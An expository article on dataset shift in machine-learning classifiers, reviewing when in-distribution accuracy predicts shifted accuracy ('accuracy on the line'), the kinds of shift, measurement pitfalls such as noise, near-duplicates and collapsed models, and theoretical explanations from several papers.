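# Kinds of dataset shift and whether in-distribution accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy

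## The accuracy trend and the kinds of shift that can break it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "frog" or "ship" for a photograph, or "tumor" or "no tumor" for a piece of tissue. Its developers fit it to labeled examples, the training data, and then test it on other examples held back from the same source. The share of these it labels correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. In use, the inputs usually come from a different source, such as another hospital, a later year or a different camera. Statisticians call this difference dataset shift, or distribution shift. The classifier's accuracy on the new data is its shifted accuracy, also often called out-of-distribution accuracy, and it is usually lower than the in-distribution accuracy.

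Developers usually know a model's in-distribution accuracy and want to know its accuracy on shifted data. Classical learning theory only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some distance between the two distributions. Unless that distance is small, the limit allows almost any result, so a model with 95% in-distribution accuracy might score 94% or 50% on the new data. Measurements on large collections of models have shown a much more regular relationship between the two accuracies than the theory guarantees.

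### The scatter plot, the probit scale and effective robustness

To test whether in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, researchers train many models on the same data, varying their design and training settings, and score each one on an in-distribution test set and a shifted one. They then draw a scatter plot with one point per model, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical. A point on the diagonal represents a model that is equally accurate on both sets. In practice, most points lie below the diagonal, and for many pairs of test sets they fall close to a single rising line. This pattern is called the accuracy trend, or "accuracy on the line". It is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the definitions of the two accuracies. Where it holds, researchers can use the line to estimate a new model's shifted accuracy from its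 in-distribution accuracy alone.

The line is usually straighter after a change of scale. Accuracy stops at 100%, so a straight line in raw percentages must sooner or later run into the ceiling. The probit scale replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 90% becomes 1.28, because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. On the same scale 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes 2.33, and the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 61%. The trend then has the form

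Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset.

For example, a hypothetical line with slope 0.9 and offset −0.3 can be applied to a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy, which is 1.28 on the probit scale. The line maps 1.28 to 0.85, and Φ converts 0.85 to a predicted shifted accuracy of 80%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the probit scale improved the fit for two image test sets. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.98 on raw axes and 1.0, after rounding, on probit axes.

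Once there is a line, a model's distance from it becomes interesting. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, start from a pair of hypothetical models. One falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, the other from 90% to 76%. The model that starts at 90% has the higher shifted accuracy, but it also loses 14 points where its rival loses 5. To separate robustness from plain accuracy they define effective robustness as

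ρ(*f*) = shifted accuracy of *f* − β(in-distribution accuracy of *f*),

where β is the trend fitted to ordinary models. By the invented line above, β is about 68% for the model at 80% and 80% for the model at 90%, which gives them effective robustness of +7 and −4 points. When Taori and colleagues applied the measure to 204 models trained for ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, most techniques that promised robustness left models on or near the line. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. Even there the gains among accurate models on newly collected test sets were modest, on the order of one or two points, and some models with far more data gained nothing.

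But a positive ρ means little by itself. Miller and colleagues point out that making a model worse can lift it above a probit line. If a ten-class model with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 80% shifted accuracy answers at random half the time, its accuracies fall to 50% and 45%. The invented line predicts 38% shifted accuracy for a model at 50%, so the damaged model's ρ is +7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for relative robustness, a gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the intervention.

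### The measurements of Miller and colleagues

The broadest early evidence for the trend comes from the same 2021 study. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to modern neural networks, and ran about 100,000 evaluations of them and their intermediate checkpoints. Each fit uses only some of these models. The table lists some of the study's pairs of distributions and the number of models used for each fit.

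| Training data | Shifted test set | Models in the fit | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation with other annotators | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
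| FMoW-WILDS (land use in satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS (animals in camera-trap photos), pretrained models | Photos from other camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | Photos from other camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is particularly important because changes over time and differences between regions occur naturally. (For iWildCam, the score is macro F1, which averages over classes and so gives rare species more weight than accuracy does.) On CIFAR-10.2, changing the training settings, training for less time and using smaller samples of the training data all kept models on the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case.

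Pretraining, in which a model first learns from another dataset, had a less uniform effect. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then tuned to the task stayed on the common line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but with higher accuracy. On the camera-trap photos, they formed a separate line. ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also departed from the CIFAR-10 line, toward the diagonal. The trend therefore depends on the family of models as well as the pair of test sets, and a line fitted to one family may predict another's shifted accuracy poorly.

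The study also reports counterexamples. The linear fit had an R² of 0.990 for artificial fog on CIFAR-10 images, but 0.44 in one comparison for simple Gaussian noise, and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, showed no precise linear trend. The study concludes that not all shifts have linear trends, and it leaves open which ones do. Most of its tight fits come from re-created test sets, related benchmarks and mild image changes, and later work has mostly looked for harsher shifts.

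### Three changes to the trend, and one that leaves it alone

A drop in average accuracy does not break the trend. A standard neural network loses 8 to 9 points between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, but the R² for that pair is still 0.995. The line lies below the diagonal, so the predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 is lower. A ten-point drop in a deployed model's accuracy does not, on its own, show whether in-distribution accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy.

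However, a shift can lower the slope. Suppose a developer raises in-distribution accuracy from 90% to 95%, starting from a shifted accuracy of 70%. Shifted accuracy rises to 81% with a probit slope of 1, but only to 76% with a slope of 0.5, and it stays at 70% with a slope of zero. The prediction is still precise if the points stay close to the line. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) describe a flat line as the mark of a severe shift, under which no model does well.

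A shift can also scatter the points away from a straight line. Across the models in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025), accuracy on ImageNet correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-V2 at *r* = 0.99, but at only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, on artistic renditions and on a set of deliberately difficult photographs. At a correlation of 0.6, a straight line leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. In the extreme case, the points form a vertical streak because models that are equally accurate in-distribution differ widely on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, meaning that the training task admits several solutions that score alike, not all of which stay accurate after the shift.

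Selecting models by in-distribution accuracy works worst when the trend is negative, so that models that do better on familiar data tend to do worse on new data. In-distribution accuracy may still predict shifted accuracy, but the model with the highest score is then likely to be a poor choice. Teney and colleagues found negative trends, to varying degrees, on four of the five datasets they studied in addition to their main case, though they concede that they cannot say how common such trends are. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes one way a negative trend can arise, which is when the training data combines wrong labels with nuisance features that have no real bearing on the label.

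Two later papers examine why reversals seemed so rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, audited leading benchmarks and found that shifted accuracy still rises with in-distribution accuracy on most of them. They conclude that these benchmarks probably do not contain the shifts that would expose a model's reliance on unstable features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched within shifted test sets for subsets on which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Some of the subsets they found made up more than half of the test set. Shifted accuracy can therefore rise with in-distribution accuracy over a whole test set while falling over a large part of it. Because the method looks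 for such subsets, the result does not show that a given deployment will resemble one of them.

### Five kinds of shift

The usual names for kinds of shift come from probability. Write *X* for the input and *Y* for its label. The joint distribution, which gives the frequency of every combination of input and label, factors in two equivalent ways:

P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) P(*Y* | *X*) = P(*Y*) P(*X* | *Y*).

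In covariate shift, P(*X*) changes while P(*Y* | *X*) stays fixed. For example, a phone app learns to name trees from summer photographs, and people then use it in winter. Bare branches become common, but the correct label for any given picture stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

In label-proportion shift, P(*Y*) changes while P(*X* | *Y*) stays fixed. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza in winter, but influenza produces the same symptoms as in summer. Other names for it are label shift, target shift and prior probability shift.

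Concept shift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). For example, after someone tires of a newsletter, they label as junk a message they would once have labeled as wanted mail, even though the text is identical.

The other two kinds of shift concern the features a model has learned to use. A cue is any feature of the input that a model uses to predict the label, and a cue is spurious if its association with the label is not stable across distributions. In the standard example, given in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, cows in the training photographs usually stand on pasture and camels on sand, so a model may learn to recognize the ground instead of the animal.

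Cue reversal is a shift in which the spurious cue points to the opposite label, as when the new photographs show cows on a beach and camels in a meadow. In cue removal, the cue is absent or carries no information, as in a picture book that prints every animal on plain white. Removal takes away information the model relied on, while reversal leads it to the wrong label. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates this with faces. A model trained only on black-haired people gave less confident predictions when everyone in the test set had gray hair. When the test set instead swapped the link between gender and hair color, the model's predictions swapped too.

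### Where the kinds overlap

A single shift can belong to several of these five kinds. In the example of the cow on the beach, the background cue has reversed, because sand used to appear with camels. But the full input includes the cow, and the correct label for that picture is "cow" both before and after the shift. Pictures like it have become more frequent, but P(*Y* | *X*) has not changed, so the cue reversal is also a covariate shift when *X* is the full input. Teney and colleagues define their shifted data as covariate shift, and their leading example of a reversed trend is a swap of backgrounds between two classes.

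This holds only if the rest of the picture determines the label. Suppose a blurred shape could be either a cow or a camel, and in the training data nine in ten such shapes on grass are cows. After the backgrounds swap, one in ten is a cow. The same picture now has different label probabilities, so in this case the cue reversal is a concept shift.

Changes in class proportions cause similar confusion. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of other patients. If 5% of all patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.30; if 30% do, the probability is 0.77. P(*Y* | *X*) changes even though influenza causes fever as often as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the confusion by reserving "concept shift" for cases where both P(*Y* | *X*) and P(*X* | *Y*) change. When the input fully determines the label, a change in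 class proportions leaves P(*Y* | *X*) unchanged, so it is both a label-proportion shift and a covariate shift.

Real shifts may also combine these kinds in sequence. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that critics find covariate shift and label-proportion shift each too narrow on its own for common tasks, and analyzes a broader class that arises when one follows the other. The name of a shift alone is a poor guide to whether in-distribution accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy. New photographs collected the same way as the originals and photographs of cows on beaches can both be covariate shifts. The trend may hold for the new photographs but reverse for the beach photographs, depending on how much the models rely on grass to recognize cows.

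## Measuring the trend without being misled by noise or model choice

A scatter plot can show that a shift has broken the accuracy trend only if the plot would have revealed an intact trend. Noise from small test sets can obscure a real trend, and the choice of models can hide it or create a false one.

### Which models to plot

The plot should include the kind of model whose shifted accuracy someone wants to predict. Miller and colleagues trained each model independently and plotted it as one point, without averaging over random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their mix of simple and deep models covered a wide range of accuracy.

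Miller and colleagues dropped very weak models, those below 10% accuracy, from the satellite experiment because these models added noise. Three weak ImageNet models lay fairly close to the line for standard networks on four shifted test sets but farther from it on three others, so extending a line beyond the accuracies used to fit it is risky.

No single number of models is always enough. With 10 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95, and with 100 models the interval narrows to 0.72 to 0.86. But models are rarely independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models in data from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between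 models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Fifty variants of one network therefore probably provide less evidence about the trend than fifty unrelated models would.

### How noise hides a line

Suppose a set of models has true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points on both test sets, and the true points lie exactly on a line of slope 1. Each test set is finite, so each measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The variance on each axis rises from 4 to 4 + 1 = 5, but the covariance stays at 4 because the errors are independent. The measured accuracies then have a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8 and an R² of 0.64, and the fitted slope also falls from 1 to 0.8, an effect called attenuation. The unexplained 36% of the variance is all sampling error, though it could be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

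Using models with a wider range of accuracies greatly reduces the effect of these errors on R². If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, R² would be 0.98 with the same errors. Larger test sets also help, because they make the errors smaller. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent examples is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), so at 90% accuracy it is 1 point with 900 examples and 0.3 points with 10,000. With errors of 0.3 points, R² for the original set of models would be 0.96.

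One can also correct the observed correlation for attenuation by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two axes' reliabilities. An axis's reliability is the share of its measured variance that comes from true differences between models. In the example, the observed correlation and both reliabilities are 0.8, so the corrected correlation is 0.8/0.8 = 1. The correction can overshoot because models scored on the same examples share part of their error. A test set that happens to be easy is easy for most of them, which shifts the whole cloud of points without scattering it.

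### Axes, summaries and error bars

Miller and colleagues found that the logit scale, which replaces accuracy *a* with log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), straightened the trends about as well as the probit scale. Either scale helps most when the models cover a wide range of accuracy, and the choice of scale matters little when the range is only a few percentage points.

R² doesn't measure the line's direction or steepness, so the slope should be reported with it. R² can also mislead when the line is flat, as it can be when the shift is very large, because R² is then near zero even if every model lies within half a point of the line. The typical vertical distance from the line, in accuracy points, is more useful for prediction.

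A rank correlation may be enough for choosing between models. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that have the same order on both test sets, minus the share that have opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.8 means that the model with the higher in-distribution accuracy also has the higher shifted accuracy in 90% of pairs. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) used τ to summarize 3,000 architectures on eight shifted datasets. Changing the axis scale doesn't change τ, but τ can't be used to predict a model's shifted accuracy.

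A single correlation across all models can also hide a trend that reverses. This happened in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which studied the related task of detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Detection improved as in-distribution accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard network, and then got worse as accuracy rose further.

Miller and colleagues put 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution, around each point. A model that is right on 900 of 1,000 examples gets an interval of about 88.0% to 91.8%. The interval assumes independent examples, so it is too narrow if the test set contains several versions of the same one. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026), which tests models on deliberately damaged inputs, handles this with a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times and recomputes the result. It first averages over the damaged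 versions of each example and then redraws the original examples 1,000 times. To compare two models, it redraws the per-example differences between them, so that noise common to both cancels. To estimate the uncertainty of the line, one can also redraw the models, preferably in whole families.

### Camelyon17-WILDS, where the line is missing

Camelyon17-WILDS is the best-known natural shift without a clear trend. The task is to classify whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains any tumor. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that contributed no training data, and hospitals differ mainly in how they stain and scan their slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

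Shifted accuracy can vary widely between random seeds, even for one architecture. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, trained the same model on Camelyon17 with 10 seeds and found a standard deviation of 6.4 points in accuracy at the test hospital. It therefore specifies 10 seeds for Camelyon17, compared with 3 for other datasets.

Miller and colleagues tested several possible causes by changing the training and measuring R² again.

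| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopped early, using in-distribution validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Stopped early, using separate shifted validation data | – | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random color changes that imitate differences between hospitals | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging ten runs did not tighten the standard fit, so luck in training was probably not the main cause of the scatter. Pretraining made the fit worse. The color changes removed most of the scatter, which suggests that models differ in how much they rely on the color of the stain. But they also gave every model fairly high in-distribution accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would follow the same line. Miller and colleagues leave open why stopping early on in-distribution data helped so much.

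They also considered near-duplicates, because Camelyon17-WILDS has only 50 slides, 10 of them from the test hospital, and patches from one slide look alike. To test the effect, they built artificial test sets for telling airplanes from cats. They took varying numbers of images per class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and made altered copies until each set had 10,000 images. R² was 0.66 with few originals and 0.94 with many. Near-duplicates in the training data lowered R² much less, to 0.89 even with only two originals per class.

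Near-duplicates in the test set matter because the standard error of accuracy depends on the number of independent examples. If a model treats all copies of an image alike, 10,000 copies of four originals are worth only four examples. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is then 15 percentage points, but counting every copy as independent gives 0.3. The simulation shows that near-duplicates can eliminate a linear trend, but not that they did so in Camelyon17.

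*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reports that accuracy on fewer than 1,000 held-out patches from the test hospital had a correlation of 99.87% with accuracy on the hospital's full test set, so the choice of patches doesn't explain the differences between models. But all the patches come from the same ten slides, and the models might rank differently on other slides from that hospital.

### Two lines in one plot

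Miller and colleagues trained ten architectures on the camera-trap photos of iWildCam-WILDS, both from scratch and after pretraining on ImageNet, and the pretrained models formed a separate line. They conjecture that ImageNet's more varied camera angles teach a model to handle viewpoints absent from the training photos. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, which might be why pretraining created no second line for them.

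Pooling two such groups can make the trend appear to break. Suppose two model families each lie exactly on a line of slope 1, with one line 6 points higher, and their in-distribution accuracies have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2 points. In-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy perfectly within each family, yet a single line fitted to equal numbers of models from both has an R² of only 0.31. Marking the families in the plot and fitting each one separately avoids this problem.

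Like pretraining, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) may separate models. Among the pretrained iWildCam models, those trained with weight decay seemed to lie above the line for those trained without it, though the models with the best scores on both test sets used no weight decay. For models trained from scratch, measurement error was too large to tell whether weight decay made a difference.

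The choice of in-distribution test set can also obscure the trend. The first version of iWildCam-WILDS randomly divided photos from the same cameras between the training set and the in-distribution test set. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so many test photos showed the same animal as a training photo, moments apart. On that version, the pretrained models had similarly high in-distribution scores but very different shifted scores, so they formed a nearly vertical streak on the plot. The later version splits the photos by date, and the trend is much clearer. Both versions use new cameras for the shifted test. Some training details also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause of the change.

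### Inverse trends that a narrow choice of models can hide

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed negative trends because they examined too narrow a set of models. Their main experiment again uses Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the training data (epochs). This gave 1,000 ordinary models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and penalizes them for relying on the same features, which gave 24,000 more.

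Teney and colleagues made a separate plot for each of the ten original networks. In nearly all of them, the ordinary models showed a negative trend across epochs, though within a narrow band of in-distribution accuracy. The more diverse models covered a wider range and made the pattern obvious in some plots, where shifted accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot, the negative trends vanished and the points formed a vertical streak.

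For five more datasets, they plotted every epoch of training under several standard methods. The negative pattern was clear for research abstracts from a later period and for Waterbirds, where the link between bird and background reverses. For toxic comments, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole network was trained and minimal when only the last layer was. Yearbook portraits and hospital readmissions showed mostly positive trends, though the portraits had a small trade-off at the very top.

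The objection holds for some shifts, but how much it matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding when to stop training should plot the checkpoints of each run separately. Someone choosing among finished models needs a plot of finished models, and the Camelyon17 checkpoints provide little evidence about that choice. The clearest negative trends also come from models that Teney and colleagues deliberately made diverse, using settings chosen to give a wide range of in-distribution accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found that checkpoints stayed on the common line throughout training.

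Teney and colleagues are more convincing when they criticize studies that discard every model without top in-distribution accuracy. They cite a benchmark study that reported no correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy among methods that all scored 98–99% in-distribution. With so little spread, the study was very unlikely to detect a correlation. If the true spread in each accuracy is no larger than its sampling error, even a perfect linear relationship shows a measured correlation of at most 0.5.

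### A false line made by collapsed models

A wide choice of models can also mislead if some of them have failed. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained 934 model configurations from seven families to predict from census data whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the models on data from California and tested them on Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas and Puerto Rico. They trained each configuration once on the original table and again on text embeddings, for which a language model turns a sentence describing each person into a list of 4,096 numbers. They used four different language models to make the embeddings.

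Many of the models trained on embeddings collapsed, predicting the same class for everyone. In one family tested on Puerto Rico, 125 of 203 configurations (62%) collapsed completely or almost completely. A model that always predicts the lower income class is right as often as that class occurs, which is 62.0% of the time in California and 89.4% in Puerto Rico, so all 125 models fall at practically the same point.

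Mattioli and colleagues report that this cluster of points gave the embedding models a much higher R² than the models trained on the table, although the models that had not collapsed were far from forming a line. To see how this can happen, suppose the other 78 models were scattered at random around 80% in both places, with standard deviations of 2 points in California and 5 in Puerto Rico. Those 78 models would show no trend, but a line fitted to all 203 points would slope downward with an R² of about 0.67.

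Accuracy alone may not expose the problem, since the collapsed models were apparently among the best in Puerto Rico. Macro F1 lowers their scores because they never identify the rarer class, but Mattioli and colleagues still found false correlations with it. Their workshop paper uses examples picked to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how common such false correlations are. Researchers can easily check for collapsed models anyway by counting how often each model predicts each class, then set aside those that nearly always give the same answer. The rule for removing models should depend on their predictions and be fixed before anyone looks at the fit, since removing models because they lie far from the line would make almost any trend look reliable.

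## What each kind of shift is predicted to do to the trend

Examples that two models both get right, or both get wrong, contribute equally to their accuracies, so a shift can change the models' ranking only through examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference in accuracy is the share of examples that only the better model gets right minus the share that only the worse one gets right. Suppose model A has an in-distribution accuracy of 80% and model B has 70%. If only B is right on 5% of examples, then only A is right on 15%. B overtakes A if a shift more than triples the ratio of the first group to the second. The main theories of the accuracy trend give conditions under which such reversals don't happen and the points stay close to a line.

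### Models that get the same examples right

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the dominance probability, which is the probability that the less accurate of two models is right on an example and the more accurate one is wrong. It is 5% in the case above. If it is zero for every pair, the models are ordered, meaning each is right wherever a less accurate model is right. If models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their errors independently, the dominance probability would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%.

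Real models are much closer to ordered than that. Among 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra found a dominance probability below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The probability fell as the difference in accuracy between the two models grew. Mania and Sra leave open whether the models resemble each other because of shared training data, similar designs or something else.

Ordered models do not always follow a linear trend. Mania and Sra give an example with three ordered models whose accuracies are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. All three are right on 60% of examples, only the best two are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on a further 10%. A shift changes these shares to 50%, 40% and 0%, so the accuracies become 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The line through the worst and best models predicts 0.7 for the middle one, which is 0.2 too low. This could be a pure covariate shift, since only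 the frequency of the examples has to change, not their labels.

Mania and Sra therefore also limit how much the shift can change the frequency of the examples that separate models. Three models can produce eight patterns of right and wrong answers on an example. The patterns in which all are right or all are wrong don't matter, because a change in their frequency moves all three points up or down together. For each of the other six patterns, *A*, the condition is

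(1 − δ₁) P(*A*) − ν₁ ≤ Q(*A*) ≤ (1 + δ₂) P(*A*) + ν₂,

where P(*A*) is the probability of the pattern in-distribution and Q(*A*) its probability after the shift. The two δ terms limit proportional changes, and the two ν terms allow small absolute ones. The inputs themselves may look very different, provided that these patterns remain about as common as before.

For ordered models with accuracies μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ μ₃, this condition limits how far the middle model can lie from the line through the other two. If both ν terms are zero, the vertical distance is at most

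(δ₁ + δ₂)/2 × 2(μ₂ − μ₁)(μ₃ − μ₂)/(μ₃ − μ₁).

Nonzero ν terms add a little to this. Mania and Sra estimated the four numbers for ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 from all 274,560 patterns that their 66 models define. They obtained δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. With these values, ordered models at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 can deviate from a line by at most 0.055.

Limiting the shift is not enough without the ordering. In another example, three models have the same in-distribution accuracies as before but make their errors independently. A shift consistent with the same four numbers changes their accuracies to 0.646, 0.573 and 0.826. The middle model is now 0.163 below the line and less accurate than the model it beat in distribution. But the ordering doesn't have to be perfect. When Mania and Sra allowed dominance probabilities of up to 0.05, a numerical search put the largest possible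 deviation at 0.084.

The same condition also limits the slope. If the models are ordered and both ν terms are zero, any difference in accuracy between two models is multiplied by a factor between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂. The trend then can't turn negative, though it becomes flat if the patterns that separate the models vanish. A negative trend requires examples that only the less accurate models get right.

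Mania and Sra's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. CIFAR-10.1 meets the closeness condition only with δ₂ = 1.7, which makes the guarantee very weak, yet its line is one of the straightest recorded. The closeness condition is also hard to use for prediction, because estimating Q(*A*) takes labeled shifted data, which could be used to measure shifted accuracy directly. Dominance is easier to check because it needs only the in-distribution test set. A new model that correctly classifies many examples that more accurate models get wrong may not follow the old line. Mania and Sra suspect that this is why CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, was unusually robust on ImageNet-V2.

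### Shifts in a direction unrelated to the models

Miller and colleagues derive a line on the probit scale from a simple model of the data. Two classes, labeled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, are equally common. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, normally distributed around the mean *y***μ** with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier weights the numbers by **θ**, adds them up and predicts the sign of the total. On the probit scale, its in-distribution accuracy is **θ**·**μ**/(‖**θ**‖σ), which is the strength of the signal it uses divided by the noise.

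The shift multiplies the mean by α and the noise by γ, and then moves the mean a distance β in a random direction **Δ**. The shifted accuracy of the classifier becomes

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × **θ**·**Δ**/‖**θ**‖.

Only the last term can differ between models with equal in-distribution accuracy. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so this term is usually tiny. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size is at most (β/γσ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/*d*). For β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the bound at 95% probability is 0.14 with 100 dimensions and 0.004 with 100,000. The models therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest neighbors and random forests followed the same line in a simulation with 100,000 dimensions.

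The crucial assumption is that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. Miller and colleagues ran simulations that violated this assumption. When they chose **Δ** to harm one classifier, the trend broke down, most of all for that classifier. When they instead added 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution related to the shifted one, shifted accuracy rose and in-distribution accuracy fell, and each amount of extra data produced its own approximate line. This may explain why pretrained models sometimes form a separate line.

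Noise can also break the trend when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. A classifier can reach high in-distribution accuracy by relying on directions with little variation, where a small difference between the classes is easy to detect. Noise of equal strength in every direction harms such a classifier most. Noise with the same covariance as the data, which varies most where the data do, reduces every classifier's signal-to-noise ratio by the same factor and so preserves the line.

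Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by adding each kind of noise, at similar strength, to the test images. R² was 0.93 for noise with the same covariance as the images and 0.44 for equal noise in every direction. The comparison is convincing because it used the same models and images for both kinds of noise. However, Miller and colleagues don't explain why many image corruptions give a straighter trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

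### When pure covariate shift keeps the line

The shift in Miller and colleagues' theorem moves the class means, which generally changes the probability of each label for a given input, so it isn't a pure covariate shift. Two other papers hold that probability fixed.

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) studies a network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the last layer is trained. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and the paper measures its squared error. The inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes only their covariance. The results hold in the limit where the number of training examples, the input dimension and the number of random features all grow in proportion.

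If the network has more random features than training examples and no penalty on its weights, its shifted error is an exact linear function of its in-distribution error as the number of features varies, and the slope is never negative. A hard shift moves variation toward directions that varied little in training. When the inputs keep the same overall scale, the slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet models, for which the slope was above 1 on grayscale images and below 1 on images on which human annotators largely agreed.

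The same trend can have a slope below 1 on the probit scale and above 1 in raw accuracy. With a probit slope of 0.7 and no offset, raising in-distribution accuracy from 70% to 71% raises shifted accuracy by about 0.8 points, but raising it from 95% to 96% adds about 1.5 points. A raw-accuracy slope above 1 for a hard shift is therefore consistent with the account by Miller and colleagues, in which a weaker signal lowers the probit slope.

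When the network has fewer features than training examples, the relation is strongly curved instead of exactly linear. Tripuraneni and colleagues suggest that very small models predict close to chance, so their error is about the same on both distributions. A small penalty on the weights leaves the relation nearly linear. The models in this theory differ only in size, so the theory can't show whether models of different designs would fall on the same line.

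LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, study linear models trained with a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared weights) on inputs that vary only within a subspace, a limited set of directions. In high dimensions, classifiers with the same in-distribution error then have the same shifted error, even if they were fitted with different loss functions, amounts of data or levels of label noise.

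For classification the relation always rises, but its shape depends on the shift. Suppose the shifted data vary only in directions already present in training. If *e* is the in-distribution error rate and *e*′ the shifted one, then

tan(π*e*′) = √*k* × tan(π*e*).

Here *k* is above 1 if the shift emphasizes directions with little influence on the label, and below 1 if it emphasizes influential ones. With *k* = 4, an error of 10% becomes 18%, and an error of 5% becomes almost 10%. This curve is very close to a line of slope 1 on the probit scale. New directions instead limit shifted accuracy, because training can't teach a model how to use them. If an eighth of the signal that determines the label lies in new directions, a classifier with no in-distribution error still has a shifted error of about 11.5%. The trend still rises but flattens below perfect accuracy.

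Squared error in regression requires a stricter condition. LeJeune and colleagues prove that shifted squared error rises consistently with in-distribution squared error only if the shift emphasizes directions regardless of their influence on the output, and the relation is then a straight line. They also show in simulations that the logistic and hinge losses, which are often used to train classifiers, need not have a consistent rising relation even when the error rate does. In-distribution accuracy may therefore predict shifted accuracy even when the validation loss does not predict the shifted loss.

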